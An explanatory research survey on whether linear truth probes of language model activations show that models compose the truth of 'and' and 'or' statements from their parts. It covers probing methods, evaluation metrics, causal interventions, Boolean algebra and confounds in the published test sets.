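# Whether language models build the truth of "and" and "or" statements from the truth of their parts

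## Compound statements and truth probes: the background

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing a sentence and predicts whether the sentence is true. Such probes often do very well on short factual claims. Compound statements, which join two claims with "and" or "or", are harder because their truth depends on both claims and on the word that joins them.

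An atomic statement makes one factual claim, such as "The city of Paris is in France" or "The city of Dortmund is in Germany". Naming the wrong country makes either statement false. Two statements that can each be true or false give four combinations, called truth cells. TF, for instance, means that the first statement is true and the second is false.

| Cell | First part | Second part | Joined by "and" | Joined by "or" |
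|---|---|---|---|---|
| TT | Paris is in France | Dortmund is in Germany | true | true |
| TF | Paris is in France | Dortmund is in Japan | false | true |
| FT | Paris is in Peru | Dortmund is in Germany | false | true |
| FF | Paris is in Peru | Dortmund is in Japan | false | false |

A conjunction ("and") is true in one of the table's four cells, and a disjunction ("or") is true in three. The table uses the inclusive "or", which is true when both parts are true. Everyday English also has an exclusive "or", as in "soup or salad", which is false in that case.

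"And" and "or" are truth-functional, meaning that the truth values of the parts determine the truth value of the whole. Given those values, a truth table is enough to evaluate the statement, with no further facts about the world. "Because" is not truth-functional. "Paris is in France because Dortmund is in Germany" is false even though both parts are true, while many other "because" statements with two true parts are true.

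### Activations, layers and the final token

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vectors it receives, so a running total builds up at every token (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024, *Truth is Universal*). Researchers call this total the residual stream. An activation is its value at one token after one layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main open model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each. A sentence of twenty tokens therefore yields 640 activations, and a researcher has to decide which to probe.

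Most studies probe the final token, usually the full stop, because only activations at the end of the sentence can reflect both parts. These models use a mechanism called attention, which lets the vector at one position draw on earlier positions but not later ones. In the sentence "It is the case both that the city of Paris is in France and that the city of Dortmund is in Germany", the activations at "France" therefore can't hold any information about Dortmund.

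The final token can carry the truth of the statement, and Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for evidence that it does. They used activation patching on Llama-2 models. They gave the model two labelled examples, then the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", then the words "This statement is:", and recorded how strongly it favoured TRUE over FALSE as the next word. They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and saved the activations. They then reran the Chicago prompt, replacing its activations with the Toronto ones at one position and layer at a time.

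In Llama-2-13B, the swaps affected the answer at three places. The effects at the city name and at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, are unsurprising. The third place was the last word of the statement together with its full stop. The text there is identical in both prompts, so the activations can differ only in the information carried over from earlier positions. Marks and Tegmark hypothesise that these activations store the truth value of the statement. The 70B model showed this third effect for city statements but not for statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

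Researchers agree less about which layer to probe. For each layer, Bürger and colleagues calculated the ratio of the variance between the true and false groups to the variance within each group. They chose the layer where this ratio peaked, which was layer 12 in Llama-3-8B. Poulis and colleagues point out that different tasks peak at different layers, and they train a separate probe at every layer. This looks safer for comparing kinds of statement, because a probe that fails on conjunctions at layer 12 might succeed at layer 20, and researchers who tested only layer 12 would see only the failure.

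### How the probes work

A model's activations can distinguish true statements from false ones even when its answers do not, so asking the model is not enough. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested six open base models (models with no training as assistants) and their assistant versions on statements with and without "not". Probes identified the true statements with scores at or near the maximum in every model, but the answers of several base models did not use that information.

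A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights form a vector w, called the truth direction, and a high total counts as "true". Common methods differ in how they find w.

**Logistic regression** starts from statements with true/false labels. Let h be an activation and μ the average activation over the training statements. The probe's output is

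p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

**Mass-mean probing**, which Marks and Tegmark proposed, needs labels too but no training loop. Let μ⁺ be the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones. The truth direction is just the difference between them:

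θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, with output p(true) = σ(θ · h)

When the test statements are of the same kind as the training statements, they use a corrected probe, σ(θᵀ Σ⁻¹ h), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their group means. They leave out the correction for new kinds of statement.

The two methods can give different directions on the same data. Suppose activations had only two numbers. Truth contributes (1, 0) to a true statement and (−1, 0) to a false one, and an unrelated feature, such as city size, contributes some multiple of (1, 1). City size averages out in the two group means, so mass-mean probing returns (2, 0), which points along the truth feature. But city size also changes the first number, so scores along that direction are noisy. Logistic regression gives a direction near (1, −1), where the contribution of city size cancels. This direction classifies better but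 points 45 degrees away from the truth feature. Any claim about whether two truth directions align therefore has to be reported with the method used to find them.

Marks and Tegmark also found evidence that the difference can matter inside real models. They took directions from city statements, added them to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, and measured how much the model's answer changed. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model answers TRUE as confidently as it does for true statements. In Llama-2-13B, the mass-mean direction scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction scored 0.13. In the 70B model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55 respectively.

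**Contrast-consistent search (CCS)** uses no truth labels at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built it on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The method takes a set of yes/no questions and writes each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Later studies of factual statements pair each statement with its negation instead. Because the most obvious difference between the two versions is the word "Yes" or "No" itself, CCS first subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. A linear probe with a σ at the end then gives each pair two outputs, p⁺ and p⁻, and training lowers the sum of two penalties, averaged over all pairs:

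consistency = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence = (min(p⁺, p⁻))²

The consistency penalty pushes the two outputs to add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would meet that condition, but the confidence penalty rules it out by adding min(0.5, 0.5)² = 0.25 to the loss. The consistency penalty is needed too, because a probe that outputs 0 for everything has a confidence penalty of 0 but a consistency penalty of 1. For a pair with p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the consistency penalty is 0.01 and the confidence penalty is 0.04. To classify the statement, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 here, and compares the result with 0.5.

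CCS sorts statements into two groups but doesn't determine which group is the true one, because a probe that gives 1 to every true statement and 0 to every false one has zero loss, and so does a probe that does the reverse. In their tests, Burns and colleagues scored both labellings and kept the better one, which requires labels. In an appendix, they suggest a method that needs no labels. If two statements come from different groups, one must be true and the other false, so their conjunction should fall in the false group and their disjunction in the true one. Bashkansky and colleagues (2023), in *Surely You’re Lying, Mr. Model*, followed up the idea and used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. This method assumes that the model handles "and" correctly and that the probe still works on the conjunctions.

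Bürger and colleagues tested the three probes on atomic statements, training them on affirmative and negated statements about five topics and testing them on a sixth. Logistic regression averaged 94.6% correct, mass-mean probing 92.2%, and CCS 84.8%, with CCS varying far more from one training run to the next. A probe with thousands of weights might find a truth direction even if the model has not learned one. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, checked for this by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. On the randomized model, logistic regression and mass-mean probes did little or no better than guessing at telling true from false statements about animals, while on the real model they ranked every true statement above every false one.

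### Accuracy and AUROC

Studies of truth probes report two scores, accuracy and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Accuracy is the share of statements the probe labels correctly, and it depends on the threshold for calling a statement true, usually an output of 0.5. AUROC, which does not depend on this threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

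Suppose a probe gives six statements these outputs:

| Statement | Actually | Output | Label at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | 0.46 | false |
| B | true | 0.42 | false |
| C | true | 0.38 | false |
| D | false | 0.31 | false |
| E | false | 0.22 | false |
| F | false | 0.15 | false |

The probe labels all six statements false and is right about three, an accuracy of 50%. But in all nine pairs of a true and a false statement, the true one scores higher, so the AUROC is 1. Moving the threshold to 0.35 would raise accuracy to 100% without changing the probe's direction.

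This could easily happen with compound statements, which are longer than atomic ones and often share a stock opening such as "It is the case both that". If that shifts all their activations by roughly the same vector s, every score moves by roughly the same amount, w · s. The scores keep their order, but the threshold is wrong. Bürger and colleagues saw a mild version with negation, where affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds, and for their comparison they gave the mass-mean probe a threshold fitted on the training data. Another remedy is to subtract the test statements' own average activation before scoring them, which amounts to choosing a new threshold for the new kind of statement. This works for testing whether a direction carries over, but not for judging a single compound statement, because the average has to come from a set of them.

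Laubrock makes the same distinction using signal detection theory, a framework from psychology. In it, *sensitivity* is how well a judge tells two classes apart, and the *criterion* is the judge's leaning toward one answer. A shifted criterion cannot push sensitivity below chance, so an AUROC well under 0.5 means the probe ranks the two classes in reverse order.

Scores above 0.5 also need careful interpretation. Bao and colleagues report that probes trained on atomic statements carry over to both "and" and "or", but they count any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so 0.55 would pass. Garg (2026) argues more generally in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe score means little until we know what score simple features of the input would get without the model.

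### Why researchers test "and" and "or"

Probes trained only on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones, or even rank false statements above true ones. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found an AUROC near 0 on city statements containing "not", although the same probes transferred well in the middle layers. Such failures led researchers to try other logical forms, including conjunctions and disjunctions.

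A probe that tracks truth should also separate true from false statements that it was not trained on. High scores on the training topic are not enough to establish that a probe tracks truth, because other features may correlate with truth there. Marks and Tegmark give the example of "close association", the sense in which "Beijing" and "China" belong together. Among simple statements about cities, the true ones are also the ones with closely associated names, so a probe could separate true from false perfectly using association alone.

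The question matters in practice because the people who build truth probes want to use them where nobody can check the answer. Burns and colleagues had in mind models whose outputs human evaluators cannot reliably judge. In that setting there are no labels to train on or test against, so trust in a probe depends on how it performed on unfamiliar statements whose truth was known. Compound statements are easy to label for such a test, since their truth follows from the truth of their parts. They also narrow the possible explanations for a failure. If a probe correctly classifies a statement about Paris and another about Dortmund, but misclassifies the two joined by "and", gaps in the model's knowledge of geography are an unlikely explanation.

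## Five things "composed from the parts" can mean

A language model that labels "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Japan" as false might have classified the second part as false and applied the rule for "and". It might instead have used something else, such as how often the four names appear together in its training text. The idea that a model composes the truth of a statement from its parts covers at least five claims, and evidence for one may not settle the others.

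| Claim | What it means | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | The model answers correctly when asked whether a compound is true | It gets both parts right on their own but the compound wrong |
| Shared direction | One truth direction separates true from false among atomic statements and among compounds | Every direction that works on atomic statements fails on compounds |
| Readable parts | A probe can recover the truth of each part from the compound's activations | Among false conjunctions, no probe can tell a true first part from a false one |
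| Additive representation | The compound's activation is a fixed vector plus one contribution from each part | Making the first part true shifts the activation by different amounts depending on the second part |
| Use of the parts | The model computes the compound's truth from the truth values of its parts | Changing the stored truth value of a part leaves the answer the same where the truth table requires a change |

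The probes of Bao and colleagues generalized from atomic statements to statements with "and" and "or", which is evidence for a shared direction. This result provides little evidence for or against the other four claims.

Researchers can't easily rule out a shared direction or readable parts, because they can try only some of the possible probes. A probe trained only on atomic statements may fail on compounds because it picked up on association instead of truth, while a probe trained on both kinds of statement finds a direction that works for both.

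### What the parts determine and what the model computes

In linguistics and philosophy, the principle of compositionality is the idea that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine its meaning (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Compositionality*, 2004). Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, distinguish two readings of the principle. The first is about language, and holds that the parts and their arrangement fix the meaning of the whole. The second is about the people who use the language, and holds that they work out the meaning of the whole by assembling the meanings of the parts.

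Russin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans. It has ten names and ten predicates, which give 100 sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and a rule for combining them, and another a list of all 100 sentences with their meanings. The parts determine the meanings in both cases, but only the first speaker computes the meanings from the parts. Evans thought that new words could reveal the difference, because after meeting a new name in one sentence, only the first speaker could understand it with the other nine predicates.

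The parts of an "and" or "or" statement determine its truth, but this is a fact about the two words and no evidence about any model. A hundred atomic statements form 10,000 ordered pairs, and a model that had memorised a label for each conjunction would answer all 10,000 correctly. Testing the model on new statements would reveal the memorisation. But a model that passed this test might still work from the words and never compute the truth value of either part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general version of this objection, in which a procedure arrives at the right meanings but uses the expressions as well as their meanings.

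Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, found both kinds of processing in trained networks. They fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". Closer analysis showed that part of the model stored the identities of the two words, although it behaved exactly as if it stored whether the first word entails the second. They also trained a much smaller network to take four objects, w, x, y and z, and output "true" when "w equals x" and "y equals z" were both true or both false. This network computed a truth value for each equality, and its representations of these values did not break down into representations of the four objects.

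### A shared direction without readable parts

Suppose a model's final-token activation were a single number, 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. A probe trained on atomic statements would then classify every compound correctly. But conjunctions in the cells TF, FT and FF would all have the activation −1, so nobody could use a probe to tell which parts were false.

It is easy to miss this in an experiment. A probe that labels the first part true whenever the activation is 1 is right in TT, FT and FF and wrong only in TF. If the four cells are equally frequent, its accuracy is 75% and its AUROC is 0.75, even though the activation contains no information about the first part beyond the conjunction's truth value. Scoring the probe only on false conjunctions lowers the AUROC to 0.5. The equivalent check for disjunctions uses only true disjunctions.

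The parts can also be readable without a shared direction. A model could store the truth values of a compound's two parts in the first two numbers of its activation and use the third only for atomic statements.

### Readable parts that the model does not use

Now suppose the activation has three numbers. The first two hold the truth values of the parts, and the third counts how many of the parts pair a city with a closely associated country. The model calls a conjunction true when the count is 2. For simple statements about well-known cities, the parts that pair a city with a closely associated country are also the true ones, so the model answers correctly. A probe recovers both truth values perfectly from the first two numbers, but overwriting those numbers would not change any answer.

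*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the internals of models, warns that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that later steps never use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the truth probe of Bürger and colleagues reads information that Gemma-2-9B-Instruct doesn't use in its answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of directions called features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to it. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

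Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random features flipped 1%. Some of this difference is expected, since Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly because the answers were sensitive to them. They also used atomic statements and their negations, and instructed the model to answer falsely. Still, the results suggest that much of what a good truth probe picks up has little effect on the model's answers, and the same could be true of a probe for one part of a compound.

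A model can also depend on activations that reveal little to a probe. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines a vision model that counts objects in images. In its middle layers, the total can be decoded only weakly from the positions that show objects, but replacing the activations there can flip the model's prediction. So even if a probe cannot read a part's truth value at one position, a language model may still use information from that position.

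### Testing whether the model uses the parts

To test whether a model uses the stored truth value of one part, researchers have to change that value and observe the answer. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention, and it works the same way as Marks and Tegmark's activation patching. For example, the base statement could be "Paris is in Peru and Dortmund is in Germany" and the source statement "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany". The researcher copies whatever is supposed to hold the first part's truth value from the source run into the base run. If the model uses this value, its answer should change from false to true.

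*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) sets a strict standard for conjunction, under which swaps have to give the right output for all 16 ordered pairs of base and source cells. Swapping the first part's value changes the truth of the conjunction in only 4 of these pairs, those where the base's second part is true and the source has a different first value. A model that ignored the swapped value would still be right on the other 12, so a 75% success rate would be no evidence that the model uses the value. Researchers should report the four informative pairs separately.

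A failed swap is also hard to interpret. Geiger and colleagues show this with a tiny network that they built by hand to compute "and". Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two internal numbers:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The sum is 1.88 in TT, 1.28 in TF, 0.60 in FT and 0 in FF, so the network is right every time. In FT, h₁ is −0.34 and h₂ is 0.94. Replacing h₁ with 0.60, its value in TT, raises the sum only to 1.54, so the output stays "false". If h₁ stored the first part and h₂ the second, the output would change to "true".

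The network does use the parts, but each internal number mixes the two inputs because the network has rotated them by 20 degrees. Rotating the numbers back makes one equal x₁ and the other equal x₂, and every swap then has the right effect. Geiger and colleagues developed a method that searches for such rotations automatically.

Choosing the wrong probe can cause the same kind of failure. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests probes for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. Earlier researchers had found a direction that changes the model's answers, so if a probe's direction fails to change them, the probe is the cause. Marks and Tegmark's logistic regression direction, which had little effect on Llama-2-13B's answers, may be a similar case.

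Success can also mislead if the search is flexible enough. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, researchers can match any algorithm to any deep network if they allow arbitrary non-linear ways of locating the algorithm's variables in the network. In the experiments, this produced nearly perfect swap results even in networks with random weights. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) similarly argues that, without a principled standard for what counts as representing logic, every network represents all logical knowledge.

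A test of use therefore needs to restrict where and how the truth values may be stored, usually by requiring linear storage. That looks reasonable for language models, because *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model using a variable that it stores non-linearly. *Propositional compositionality in neural language models* (Li, Patil and Rawlins, 2026) reports interventions on the individual parts of conjunctions.

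### Use without a sum

A model can use the parts without representing the compound as a sum. Suppose it computes the truth value of each part by layer 10, then at layer 11 writes a single number to the final token, 1 if both parts are true and −1 otherwise. Every swap at layer 10 would have the right effect on the answer. But at layer 11, making the first part true would raise the number by 2 if the second part is true and leave it unchanged if the second part is false. In a sum, the first part would contribute the same amount in both cases.

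Whether the representation is additive can depend on the layer. In Geiger and colleagues' network, h₁ and h₂ are each a sum of contributions from the two inputs, but the final output is not.

### The algebra of "and" and "or"

Let a and b be the truth values of the two parts, with +1 for true and −1 for false. Then

AND = −1/2 + a/2 + b/2 + ab/2

OR = 1/2 + a/2 + b/2 − ab/2

The expression (1 + a)(1 + b)/4 equals 1 in the cell TT and 0 in the other three. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives +1 in TT and −1 elsewhere, and multiplying out the brackets gives the formula for AND above. The formula for OR comes from the cell FF in the same way. Exclusive "or" is −ab, because it is true when the two values differ.

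| Cell | AND | OR | Exclusive "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| TT | −1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 1 | −1 |
| TF | −1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1 | 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1 |
| FT | −1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 = −1 | 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1 |
| FF | −1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = −1 | 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1 | −1 |

O'Donnell (2021), in a textbook on Boolean functions, proves that every function of this kind has exactly one such expansion. (O'Donnell codes true as −1, which swaps the formulas for AND and OR.) The theorem also covers functions whose values are arbitrary real numbers, so it applies to each of the thousands of numbers in an activation. If h is the average activation in a cell, then

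h = m + a·u + b·v + ab·t

where m, u, v and t are vectors. The vectors u and v give the separate contributions of the two parts, and ab·t is the interaction term, which researchers can estimate from the average activations in the four cells. The representation is additive when t is zero.

The formulas also show how close AND and OR are to sums. When the four cells are equally frequent, a, b and ab are uncorrelated, and the variance of the whole is the sum of their squared coefficients. For AND, this is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4. The terms a/2 and b/2 contribute 1/4 each, so the additive part explains two thirds of the variance, and the same is true for OR. For exclusive "or", all the variance comes from ab, so the additive part explains none.

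These shares depend on the proportion of examples in each cell. If a researcher balances true and false conjunctions by making TT half of the data set and each other cell one sixth, the best additive fit explains 80% of the variance of AND, although the logic has not changed.

If each part of a statement adds separately to a total, the total takes at least three values, for when neither part is true, when one is, and when both are. A conjunction or disjunction has only two possible truth values, so expressing its truth value as a sum always requires an interaction term, which depends on both parts together.

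### Getting "and" from a sum and a threshold

Although AND and OR are not sums, thresholding a sum produces either of them:

AND = sign(a + b − 1)

OR = sign(a + b + 1)

For TT, TF, FT and FF, the expression inside the first bracket equals 1, −1, −1 and −3, and the one inside the second equals 3, 1, 1 and −1. O'Donnell calls a function that takes the sign of a weighted sum a linear threshold function.

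A linear probe is also a weighted sum with a threshold, so it can succeed by combining the parts itself, even if the model never computed the truth of the compound. Suppose the activation consists only of the numbers a and b, the truth values of the two parts. A probe with weights (1, 1) and a threshold of 1 would still classify every conjunction correctly, and a threshold of −1 would do the same for disjunctions.

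The connecting word could even set the threshold. If "and" shifted the score by −1 and "or" by +1, one probe with a threshold of 0 would work for both words, and the parts' contributions would still only be added together.

The scores in the four cells can help distinguish an additive representation from a model that has computed the compound's truth. If the representation is additive, the average scores for TT and FF, before σ turns them into probabilities, must add up to the same total as those for TF and FT. For example, if the average is 3 in TT and 1 in both TF and FT, it would have to be −1 in FF, so conjunctions with two false parts would look more false than those with one. If the probe instead reads a stored truth value for the whole conjunction, all three kinds of false conjunction should score about the same.

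Exclusive "or" gives a cleaner test, because no linear threshold function can compute it. Suppose a score c + pa + qb is positive in TF and FT and negative in TT and FF. The scores for TF and FT add up to 2c, and so do the scores for TT and FF, so c would have to be both positive and negative. With equally frequent cells, every additive score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on exclusive "or". If a linear probe can classify new statements such as "Either Paris is in France or Dortmund is in Germany, but not both", the activations must contain some interaction between the parts.

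## How the test statements are built, and what a probe can score without combining the parts

Four studies of compound statements use related test sentences. Marks and Tegmark wrote the original 1,500 conjunctions and 1,500 disjunctions about cities. Bürger and colleagues extended the method to five more topics, Bao and colleagues edited the extended sets, and Poulis and colleagues reused the city conjunctions. Some very crude probes can score well on these sentences because of how they mix true and false parts.

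### From single statements to compounds

Marks and Tegmark selected world cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants, leaving out city-states and cities that share a name with another on the list. For each of the remaining 748 cities, they wrote one true and one false statement about which country it is in, making 1,496 statements. Each country appears in the false statements about as often as in the true ones, so a statement ending in "China" is about as likely to be true as false. Knowing only the city or only the country therefore gives little help in guessing whether a statement is true.

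They joined pairs of these statements with two templates. Every conjunction has the form "It is the case both that X and that Y", and every disjunction has the form "It is the case either that X or that Y".

If each part were independently true half the time, only a quarter of the conjunctions would be true, and a probe could reach 75% accuracy by calling all of them false. Marks and Tegmark wanted half of the conjunctions to be true and the truth of one part to give no information about the other. Both conditions hold if each part is independently true with probability p, where p² = 1/2, so p = 1/√2, or about 0.707. A disjunction is false only when both parts are false, so in disjunctions each part is false with probability 0.707 and true with probability 0.293.

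Bürger and colleagues built their conjunctions in the same way, with 500 for each topic. The new topics are the meanings of Spanish words, the symbols of chemical elements, the classes of animals, the home countries of inventors, and a mixed set of scientific facts. In their disjunctions, unlike their conjunctions, both parts are about the same thing, except in the set of scientific facts. For example, one sentence places the city of Malacca either in Malaysia or in Vietnam. They made the first answer correct half the time, added a wrong second answer, and swapped the two answers in half of the sentences. At most one part can be true, so the TT cell is empty.

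These rules fix the expected share of each truth cell:

| Test set | TT | TF | FT | FF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions, all topics | 50% | 20.7% | 20.7% | 8.6% |
| Disjunctions of independent parts (Marks and Tegmark's cities, Bürger and colleagues' scientific facts) | 8.6% | 20.7% | 20.7% | 50% |
| Bürger and colleagues' other disjunctions | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Only 17% of the true city disjunctions in Marks and Tegmark have two true parts, so a model that treated every "or" as exclusive would still judge about 91% of the set correctly. In the six disjunction sets of Bürger and colleagues, about 43 of the 3,000 sentences have two true parts, so the same mistake would lower accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. These sets are nearly useless for finding out whether a model treats "or" as inclusive or exclusive.

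The empty cell also makes it impossible to estimate an interaction from the Malacca type of disjunction. The interaction term comes from comparing the average activations in all four cells, and an additive model fits any three averages exactly. Each of these sentences also requires only one fact. If a model has stored Malacca's location, it only has to detect whether "Malaysia" appears anywhere in the sentence.

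Bao and colleagues noticed that these disjunctions use "it" where the conjunctions name the subject in full, so they replaced "it" with the full subject. This made the wording more alike, but the two parts of each disjunction still concern one city. If a probe does worse on their disjunctions than on their conjunctions, the cause could be either the word "or" or the different way of choosing the parts.

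A forum post, *CCS on compound sentences*, builds its own compound sentences from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Each question comes with several correct and incorrect answers, and the post joins two answers to the same question. Each conjunction is phrased as a true-or-false question about whether the correct answer will be both of them. The post uses 1,564 conjunctions and 1,591 disjunctions, and about half of each are true. The author suspects that the disjunctions mix inclusive and exclusive "or", which is plausible because "the correct answer is either A or B" sounds odd when both answers are correct.

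### Scores from reading one part

A probe that detected only whether the first part is true, and did so perfectly, would label a conjunction true whenever its first part is true. It would be right in TT, FT and FF and wrong in TF. With the shares above, its accuracy would be 100% − 20.7% = 79.3%.

Its AUROC is the same. Every true conjunction gets the high score. Among the false ones, 20.7/50 = 41.4% also get the high score, and the remaining 58.6% get the low score. Counting a tie as half a win,

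AUROC = 0.586 + 0.414/2 = 0.793

The disjunctions of independent parts are the mirror image, so the probe also scores 79.3% and 0.793 on them. On the Malacca type it scores 75% and 0.75. A probe that uses only half the sentence would therefore easily pass the 0.5 threshold that Bao and colleagues use.

Independent sampling makes this shortcut a little less effective. If the three kinds of false conjunction were equally common, a third of them would have a true first part, and the one-part probe would have an AUROC of 2/3 + 1/6 = 0.833. In the published sets, FF is rarer, so a larger share of the false conjunctions have a true first part, and the probe can't distinguish these from true conjunctions.

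A probe on the final token seems more likely to depend too much on the second part, which is closer to that token. Marks and Tegmark saw a related effect when they used activations at the last word of a statement instead of the full stop. The largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. They used the full stop for their probes, which reduces this problem but doesn't rule out a milder dependence on the second part.

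### Scores from averaging the parts

A probe could average the truth of the two parts and ignore the connecting word. It would score 1 in TT, 0.5 in TF and FT, and 0 in FF. On conjunctions alone, the true ones would score 1 and the false ones 0.5 or 0, so the AUROC would be 1. On disjunctions alone, the true ones would score 1 or 0.5 and the false ones 0, so the AUROC would also be 1. A study that tests each set separately could therefore report perfect ranking on both for a probe that doesn't distinguish "and" from "or".

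Pooling the "and" and "or" sets, with equal numbers of statements in each cell, gives four kinds of true compound (TT with "and", and TT, TF and FT with "or") and four kinds of false compound (TF, FT and FF with "and", and FF with "or"). In the 16 pairings of a true compound with a false one, the true compound scores higher 12 times and ties 4 times, so the AUROC is (12 + 2)/16 = 0.875. Pooling equal numbers of Marks and Tegmark's conjunctions and disjunctions would give a higher AUROC, 0.914, because TF and FT are less common there.

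Even pooling can fail if researchers centre the activations by subtracting an average. Marks and Tegmark centre their data and use probes whose threshold is fixed at zero. Suppose that each test set has its own average subtracted, and that the probe's score is simply the number of true parts. The average number is 1.41 in the conjunctions and 0.59 in the disjunctions, so the centred scores are:

| Set | Two true parts | One true part | No true parts |
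|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 0.59 | −0.41 | −1.41 |
| Disjunctions | 1.41 | 0.41 | −0.59 |

All true compounds now have positive scores and all false ones negative scores. The probe would reach 100% accuracy on each set and an AUROC of 1 on the pooled data, but the researcher, not the probe, would have distinguished "and" from "or" by subtracting each set's average. If the cells were equally common, both averages would be 1, so centring would shift both sets by the same amount and the pooled AUROC would stay at 0.875.

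The averaging shortcut doesn't require a model to represent truth. A sentence's log probability (the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to it) is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so each part of a compound statement adds to the total. Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of the atomic city statements and the log probability Llama-2-70B assigns to them. A probe that tracked the text's probability could therefore behave much like one that averages the truth of the parts.

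Marks and Tegmark tested whether a probe could separate true statements from false ones by detecting likely text alone. They trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely one. These probes did badly overall, and worst on sets where true statements tend to be unlikely, such as negated ones. This is good evidence that the models represent more than likelihood. But truth and likelihood are harder to separate in compounds of affirmative city statements, because making a part true usually makes the text more likely too.

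### Controls that would expose the shortcuts

Five controls would catch most of these problems. The five studies ran few of them:

| Control | Marks and Tegmark | Bürger and colleagues | Bao and colleagues | Poulis and colleagues | *CCS on compound sentences* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores for each truth cell | no | no | no | no | no |
| "And" and "or" with the same parts | no | no | no | no | no |
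| Same parts in both orders | no | order varied, not compared | no | no | no |
| Facts absent from the probe's training data | with number-trained probes | in tests across topics | no | with arithmetic-trained probes | not stated |
| Model with random weights | no | no | atomic statements only | no | no |

The simplest control is to report accuracy separately for each cell, because this needs no new data. The one-part probe would be right about every conjunction in TT, FT and FF and wrong about every one in TF, a pattern that is not visible in its overall accuracy of 79.3%. Estimates for the rare cells would be imprecise, though. A set of 500 conjunctions has only about 43 in FF, so an accuracy near 50% there would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

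The other weakness of the published sets is that their conjunctions and disjunctions contain different pairs of parts. A better design would start with two cities and write a sentence for every combination of true and false parts, with both "and" and "or" and with the parts in both orders, which makes 16 sentences. A hundred pairs of cities would give 1,600 sentences, about as many as the existing city conjunctions. A quarter of the conjunctions and three quarters of the disjunctions would be true, so half of all the sentences would be true without any special sampling.

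In this design, probes that read only one thing would have these AUROCs:

| What the probe reads | "And" only | "Or" only | Both | Both, TF and FT only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of one part | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Average truth of the parts | 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| The connecting word | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

The last column is the most informative for a probe suspected of averaging. "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Japan" is false, but replacing "and" with "or" makes it true. A probe that ignores the connecting word gives both versions the same score. A probe that uses only the connecting word always gets this comparison right, so researchers also need separate scores for "and" and "or" statements. None of the three probes does well in every column, but a probe that adds a fixed amount for "or" to the parts' contributions would. Doing well in every column therefore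 doesn't establish that the model itself computed the compound's truth.

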